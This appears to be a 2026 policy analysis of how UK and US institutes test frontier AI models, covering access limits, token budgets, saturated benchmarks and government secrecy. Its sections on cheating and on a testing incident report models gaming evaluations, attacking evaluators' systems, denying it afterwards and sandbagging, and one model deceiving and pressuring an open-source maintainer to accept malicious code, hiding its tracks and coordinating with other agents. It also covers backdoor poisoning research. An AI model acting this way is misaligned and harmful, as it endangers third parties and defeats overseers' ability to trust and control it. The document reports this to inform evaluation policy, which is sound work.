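Two days after its directors wrote to the prime minister, AISI published a result that had surprised its staff. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI had not planted a weak route for them to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

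Even this result could be wrong in either direction. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, and no security team was trying to stop them. But they also had no internet access, and AISI had the newer model for at most four days. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' hacking skill in general, but less clearly so for breaking into a well-defended company from outside, because the head start and the lack of defenders made the task easier.

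### Limited access

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new tests, write better software for the agent or repeat tests that went wrong, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

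A short testing window is a bigger problem when tasks take a long time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, so only two such attempts would fit back to back in four days. Testers can run attempts side by side, but only if the developer lets them send enough requests. Axios found that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. AISI may get better terms than these researchers.

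The developer may also still be changing the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the version of Mythos Preview AISI tested in April completed The Last Ones exactly as often as GPT-5.5. An official comparing those results would have called the two models equal. But the version AISI tested in May also completed Cooling Tower, which GPT-5.5 never did. Giving testers more time doesn't solve this, because a model can change a lot during the 20 business days before its release.

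Testers also differ in how much of the model they can reach. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access.

| Depth | What the tester can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or without its safeguards | Skills that good questions bring out, and whether a low score was really a refusal |
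| Grey-box | Also train the model on chosen data and see how likely it considered each possible next word | Skills that ordinary questions don't bring out, and more precise scores from fewer attempts |
| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Dangerous skills that questioning misses entirely, and signs that a model is holding back |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 200 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 100 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can read the 0.5% probability from a single request.

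Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access by its depth, the background information provided and the time allowed. Level 1 is black-box access with basic information, such as the topics the training data covered. Level 2 is grey-box access with details of how the developer ran its own tests. Both allow at least 20 business days. Level 3 is white-box access with full internal test reports, and takes longer. By this standard, AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of even Level 1, although AISI could test the model without its cyber safeguards.

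The evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a model whose developer keeps the parameters private. They relied on public information, so AISI may have had deeper access than they knew. Developers worry that white-box access would let testers leak trade secrets or reconstruct parts of the model. Letting testers work through a controlled interface, or at the developer's offices, would reduce that risk. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly within reach for developers today.

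Limited access usually makes a model look less capable than it is, though a tester with no time to repeat a lucky success can also overrate it. Limited access is probably the easiest of these sources of error for a developer to exploit. A company can hand over a model late or cap the number of requests without saying anything false. Testers may not complain, because they depend on the company for access to the next model. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios.

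The Code's 20 days for testing are the clearest remedy so far, but developers don't always provide them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training, mainly because he worries that a model could do harm before release. Earlier testing would also ease the rush to test just before release.

### Stopping too soon

A tester with good access can still underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power to finish the task. *More compute, more capability* reports how models' results changed as AISI raised their token budgets. One measure was the "80% time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

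The best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours on AISI's narrow hacking tasks when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Nobody had retrained these models between measurements, so a government that saw only the lower figures would have badly underestimated what they could already do.

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the computing an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. AISI found that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. Models completed The Last Ones, which would take a human about 20 hours, only with a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

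These limits used to have little effect on test results. The AI Security Institute explained in March 2026 that older models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so tests with the same limit now miss more of what they can do.

A small token budget can also hide how fast models are improving. With budgets of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, which is probably the "under five months" in the letter to the prime minister. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. Applying the same correction to the older estimate would give a doubling time of about three months, but this is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

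More computing power doesn't always improve results. On HealthBench, the medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, so this error probably matters more for hacking than for medical advice.

Faulty software can lower a score too. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reviewed records of 6,390 test runs and found refusals, as well as failures in the tools it had given the agents.

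In a test of a dangerous skill, a developer could make its model look less capable than it is by not telling testers about settings like the two that raised Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how the score changes with budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, officials know it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is also trying to find the smallest budget at which a model's score stops rising, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

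### Tests that models have outgrown

Even with a large budget, a test can't measure improvement once models solve all of it. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human help. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Armadin had concluded by the end of 2025 that these benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells more realistic testing, so it gains if people distrust the old benchmarks, but AISI's experience has been similar. Models solved The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and then solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

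A perfect score no longer separates the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. These results also don't show how much harder the network would have to be before either model failed. Time and cost are more informative. The typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

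A model with a perfect score may still fail on new problems of the same kind. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The recent flaws may have been harder, or Astra may have learned about the older ones in training, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

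Harder tests can still reveal differences between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of the company's 22 narrow hacking challenges at least once. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attack scenarios, and FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
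| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, but the results suggest that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. So an official shouldn't assume from the zeros in the last row that models are far from solving the challenges in that row.

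Once models score at or near full marks on a test, the test understates how much a new model improves on earlier ones. If the new model saw the answers in training, its score also overstates its skill. A developer can exploit both effects. It can advertise the perfect score to customers and tell regulators that its new model scores no higher on a dangerous skill than the old one did, which must be true if the old one already had full marks.

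The usual remedy is to build a harder test, which is slow and can be expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a version of a popular benchmark that used serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments would be bidding against him. AISI plans to revise Zero Energy instead. In the next version, some attempts will start outside the network and others with a foothold inside it, so testers can measure the two stages of an attack separately.

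### Models that cheat

Sometimes a model gets a high score without doing the task. AISI calls it cheating when a model reaches the goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The results in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) come from capture-the-flag tasks. The instructions allowed models to attack some systems but not others, and nobody encouraged the models to cheat.

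AISI used another AI model to read each record of reasoning and actions and flag any attempt to cheat. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. It can still miss some attempts, so the true rates may be higher.

Each of the five models cheated in some of its 475 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences among the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks that how developers train their models matters more.

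Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task or probed the scoring software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage but said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

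When asked about the cheating afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

Cheating makes a model look more capable if testers don't notice it. Hamin and Edelman discuss the same problem at the American centre in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. For the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published results, staff read the records themselves and know of no successful cheat that has inflated a score. But reading records takes time that testers often don't have. In September or October, AISI introduced Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

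Discarding every run that involves cheating can lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the task but has shown hacking skill. A developer could dismiss that evidence as a flaw in the test to make its model look safe, or keep the cheating runs in the results to get an impressive score. Testers can avoid both problems by reporting the cheating separately and describing the skill it required.

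Models can also recognise some tests and deliberately underperform, which makes them look less capable, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this.

### When a test harms people outside it

AISI published its cheating study on 21 July 2026. Four days later, agents in another of its hacking tests began to act against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

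Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

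AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. A maintainer had refused the malicious code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. But the team found the problem through general security monitoring three days after it began, because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI could not be sure when, or to what extent, the agents understood that their targets were real.

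The incident also affected what the test could measure. When agents reuse one another's accounts, their runs are no longer independent, so a success rate calculated from them may be too high. But AISI also saw a skill it had not set out to test, manipulating strangers over several days. A score based only on whether the agent solved the network would have left this out.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had now made them and could resume most of its evaluation activity that week:

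- Staff have to justify giving an agent internet access, and finer controls limit what it can reach.
- Monitoring follows each evaluation as it runs, so that AISI can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. They limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a permitted solution.

AISI's later simulations with Astra showed that explicitly ruling out the internet also helps. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in runs AISI had selected as likely to cause trouble, Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A test therefore shouldn't rely on instructions alone to contain a model.

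The pause left a gap in the government's evidence when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI itself rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, but AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations were on hold. AISI ran simulations of the model's behaviour, but it published the Zero Energy result almost three months after the release. The pause may not have caused all of that delay, since the network took five months to build. A developer that wanted less outside testing could also cite the incident to refuse access to versions without safeguards, and that refusal would make its models look weaker.

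Safer tests can also be less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, although a real attacker could look up information and download tools. That protected outsiders, but it may have made the models look less capable than they would be in a real attack.

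## Which governments get access, and who sees the results

AISI couldn't make developers hand over their models, and on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. CAISI, the American centre, could still test the leading models, but the officials who restricted those models that summer paid little attention to its results. The administration had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them.

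### What the two institutes can insist on

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, but not for public reporting of the results. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, but only a handful appear on NIST's list of publications. That month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three newest agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

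Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting its $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has almost six times as much, which would be nearly $90 million a year, and more than three times the staff. If AISI has about 100 people, CAISI has roughly 30.

Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. CAISI's duties aren't set out in a statute, so an administration can change them at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write them into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but developers could still refuse to submit a model. Funding doesn't guarantee access either, since AISI is much richer than CAISI but was the one that didn't get access to Mythos 5.1.

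### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that gave the main role in testing American models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

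The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified benchmarks of hacking skill. The NSA's director decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
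3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

The process has large gaps as a way of learning about capabilities. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model exceptional at biology or AI research but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The period of "up to 30 days" has no minimum. It also runs up to a planned release, so nothing would prompt a developer to submit a model it meant to keep for itself, like Anthropic's Model 2. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers might decline to take part and that the order provides no new money. Critics quoted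 in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) warned that the security teams meant to do the testing had already suffered deep cuts.

The order provides for consulting the Commerce Department through NIST's director but doesn't mention CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role as leading "unclassified evaluations", which leaves the classified ones to others. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

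### Did test results change decisions?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a much stronger power. He ordered Anthropic by letter to stop exporting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. He feared that foreign intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the shutdown affected even the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos.

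Outside research, rather than a government test, triggered the decision. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government acted after learning of their report, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials already knew that models of this class were very good at hacking, because Anthropic had announced it in April and AISI had confirmed it. They learned from Amazon that ordinary customers might be able to use those skills. CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved in the decision.

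On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, after 18 days in all. By then Anthropic had promised, among other commitments listed by GovCon Wire, to let government partners test its models and safeguards earlier, with help from its technical staff. So the export controls gave officials bargaining power that CAISI's agreements lacked. But developers may hesitate to tell the government about a weakness if reporting one can take their best products off the market for weeks.

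Government testing may have mattered more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Before launch, OpenAI showed the White House what the model could do. The White House's science policy office and the Office of the National Cyber Director then asked the company to stagger the release because the government wanted to test new models' security first, according to Quartz (2026). The first release, on 26 June, went to about 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. The company complied but publicly objected to making such a process "the long-term default", as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports.

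OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is the best public evidence that American officials' work changed a frontier model, but it is weak, because Altman didn't specify the changes and had good reason to flatter the officials who would review his next model. The delay can't have been a response to the tests, because it was meant to make time for them.

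AISI's influence on the same models is easier to see than CAISI's. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, but if so, outsiders can't judge its work.

### A halt to reports and a framework that few can read

Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI still released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026). Around the same time, it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with AISI. It later released an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. NIST's list includes no new evaluation of an American model from those months.

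Perhaps the order applied only to American models, or perhaps officials relaxed it. Either way, the published record now shows how far Chinese models trail the leading American ones, but very little about what the American ones can do. Some of this imbalance has innocent reasons. CAISI owes no confidentiality to a Chinese company, and anyone can test an open-weight model, so publishing gives away less.

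The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August, by its deadline, and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. It told them it would not publish the document, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either.
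- It excludes open models.
- Companies would have to store models under high security during the review, limit staff access and keep detailed logs.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. That makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but the government learns of new capabilities late, and companies have less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

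The government has kept the framework private since then. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

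### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small set of approved organisations. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not tested the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had received access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skirts UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had previously given government researchers access at several stages of a model's development, so the institute lost more than one short test.

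Anthropic gave no reason, and the decision at first appeared to be its own. But on 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

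Stan gives no date for the request, so it may have come before or after Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that Washington was involved, since it said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access, including foreign ones. Anthropic also had good reason to be careful less than three months after the export controls. However, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so either American testers had already finished with Astra or the policy was less strict than the official claimed. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was following the government's wishes, but as far as is known the government only made a request, which Anthropic could have refused at some risk to itself.

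Even a policy of "America first, allies second" could shut AISI out of testing before release. If American officials use their full 30 days and the developer launches the next morning, AISI has no time to test, even though nobody has refused it access. AISI might get access earlier as one of the order's "trusted partners", but Axios found no clear answer on whether foreign governments could qualify.

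On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all, and credited close work with the US. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI has since had a few days with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Next Web had suggested judging Anthropic by its next major launch, which was Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, doesn't mention AISI.

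Critics drew opposite lessons from the dispute. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and called it "unserious" to base British strategy on AISI for more than another two years. McBride's argument exposes a weakness in Newton-Rex's, because even if Britain required tests of any model sold there, a developer could choose not to sell it there, and an American export order like June's could prevent the developer from complying.

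### What the European Union could test

European bodies had less access than AISI, and in April had none to Mythos Preview. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, according to The Next Web. By then Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

| Model | US agencies | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, before release | None in April |
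| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes: the NSA used it, and CAISI seems to have tested it | Yes, before release | ENISA, from 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Yes, according to the Financial Times | Not before release | ENISA had no access in mid-September |

The AI Office, not ENISA, supervises AI developers. Since August it has had the legal power to demand access to models on the EU market, but it has not publicly used that power on any Mythos model. In September the EU had access to an older model than Britain did, and had received it later, even though the EU has the strongest legal powers and Britain has none. Britain got its earlier access through goodwill, and a single request from Washington was enough to put that access in doubt.

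### How much should stay secret?

Some of the secrecy around government testing is easy to defend. The NSA has as much reason as AISI to keep its test questions from developers, and a developer that knew the threshold could stop just short of it. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help criminals repeat the attack. Developers are also likely to share more with officials who don't leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers, so agencies have reason to protect what they collect.

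These are good arguments for classifying the benchmarks but much weaker ones for hiding the framework, which is unclassified, as The Next Web notes. The government could publish the rules on who counts as a trusted partner, how long a review lasts and what happens when officials dislike a result, without revealing any test questions. Hiding the rules may even reduce what the government learns. Companies that were not briefed may decline to take part because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

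The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. To decide, members would need to know how many developers take part, whether reviews last long enough, and how often officials find something the developer missed. Classified briefings could give some members this information, but those members couldn't then ask most outside experts whether the tests were any good.

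The public can't tell how voluntary the system is. The order forbids compulsory approval, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied giving GPT-5.6 a "green light", saying none was needed. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In the letter, he supported the NSA's role and accepted that some findings need protection (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published research helps American companies and testers build better models and benchmarks, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. CAISI published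 more about Chinese models later that summer, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted this. Budd's argument about benchmarks also applies to evaluations of American models, which CAISI still doesn't publish.

AISI is more open about its results, but it has also been slow to answer to elected representatives. In September the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. He told AISI's director that the committee needed the meeting to finish its inquiry into AI and the workforce, and that members were unavailable on the date finally proposed (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

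The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the NSA without publishing its tests. The paper's main objection to the order is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

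Such assessors would be well placed to notice that a benchmark was too easy or that testers had given a model too little computing power. They would be more independent of developers than the auditors in Gujarat were of the plants that paid them. But they would depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might find it awkward to tell the NSA that its tests were poor. The proposal would also add time to a review that lasts 30 days at most. Allowing the assessors to report their disagreements to Congress would give members an independent view of the tests without making the questions public.

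## Computing power as a tool and as a clue

A government with enough chips can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, repeat published results, and train small models for experiments. When it can't get access to a model at all, the amount of computing used to train the model is a clue to what it can do.

### What a government can do with its own chips

The most direct use of computing power is to check a developer's figures. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, on cloud-based Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. According to NIST, CAISI reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to rule out errors in its own set-up. A faulty installation was therefore unlikely to explain any poor results on CAISI's other tests.

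A government can also test for risks the developer didn't report on. Z.ai published no results on whether attackers could hijack agents built on GLM-5.2, so CAISI tried 31 known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. Z.ai couldn't see CAISI's questions, limit its requests or cut off its access.

Some questions require training a model from scratch. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, to find out how much malicious text it takes to plant a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Researchers had assumed that bigger models would need proportionally more. The result matters to testers because a model with a backdoor may behave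 normally until the trigger appears. The models in the study were far smaller than frontier models, so the number may not hold for the largest ones.

### How big the public machines are

The UK's AI Research Resource consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, opened in July 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It ranked 11th in the world that November, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, although many companies don't enter their machines in the ranking. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

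The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology department (DSIT), promised the AI Security Institute (AISI) a dedicated share of this resource. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that is the value of the whole public programme, not of AISI's share. About 1,000 projects used Isambard-AI in its first year, and every call for applications drew more demand than the machine could meet. One call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers up to 1.4 million chip-hours per project, equivalent to the whole machine for about 11 days.

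The US government owns much larger machines. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 44,000 AMD chips, but it is used mainly for nuclear weapons research. CAISI used cloud-based chips for DeepSeek V4.

Leading developers have far more computing power. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, about 180 times as many as Isambard-AI has, though the two types of chip aren't equivalent. DSIT plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 for just over £1 billion. It reports that the largest cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone.

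Britain can run a very large model on its public machines, even though it can't expect to train a rival to the best models on them. Each group of four chips in Isambard-AI has about 864 gigabytes of memory, so two groups could hold a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. A few more groups would help it run at a useful speed.

### What a large evaluation costs

Public machines don't help much with closed models, which run on servers that the developer controls. Unless the developer offers free access, the tester pays by the token:

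cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI evaluation with 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Each model therefore gets 355 attempts and can use at most 17.75 billion tokens.

The price is harder to establish. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put a single 100-million-token attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. That figure charges every token at the rate for text the model writes, but an agent spends most of its tokens rereading earlier work, which is much cheaper. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that AISI later priced runs of the same length at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which also cost less per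 token than Mythos.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The table applies these figures to the 355 attempts.

| Assumption | Cost per attempt | Cost for one model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's published average | $10 | $3,550 |
| Every attempt uses all 50 million tokens, at the rate for Opus | $42.50 | about $15,000 |
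| The same, with every token at Mythos's price for written text | $6,250 | about $2.2 million |

The last row is almost certainly much too high. Public tests of AI agents are also fairly cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run of a software benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, so repeating it dozens of times would be expensive.

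For an institute with £66 million a year, the tokens for one such evaluation are a small expense. Staff time, new tasks and access to the model are probably scarcer. The cost could still grow quickly, because AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. Three more gains of that size would make each attempt cost up to eight times as much. A lower limit would save money, but models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

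McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit tenfold on FrontierMath increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average, with large differences between models. Nearly doubling it on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, added only 0.3 points. An institute can save money by raising the limit only on tests where scores are still climbing.

### Can computing power replace access?

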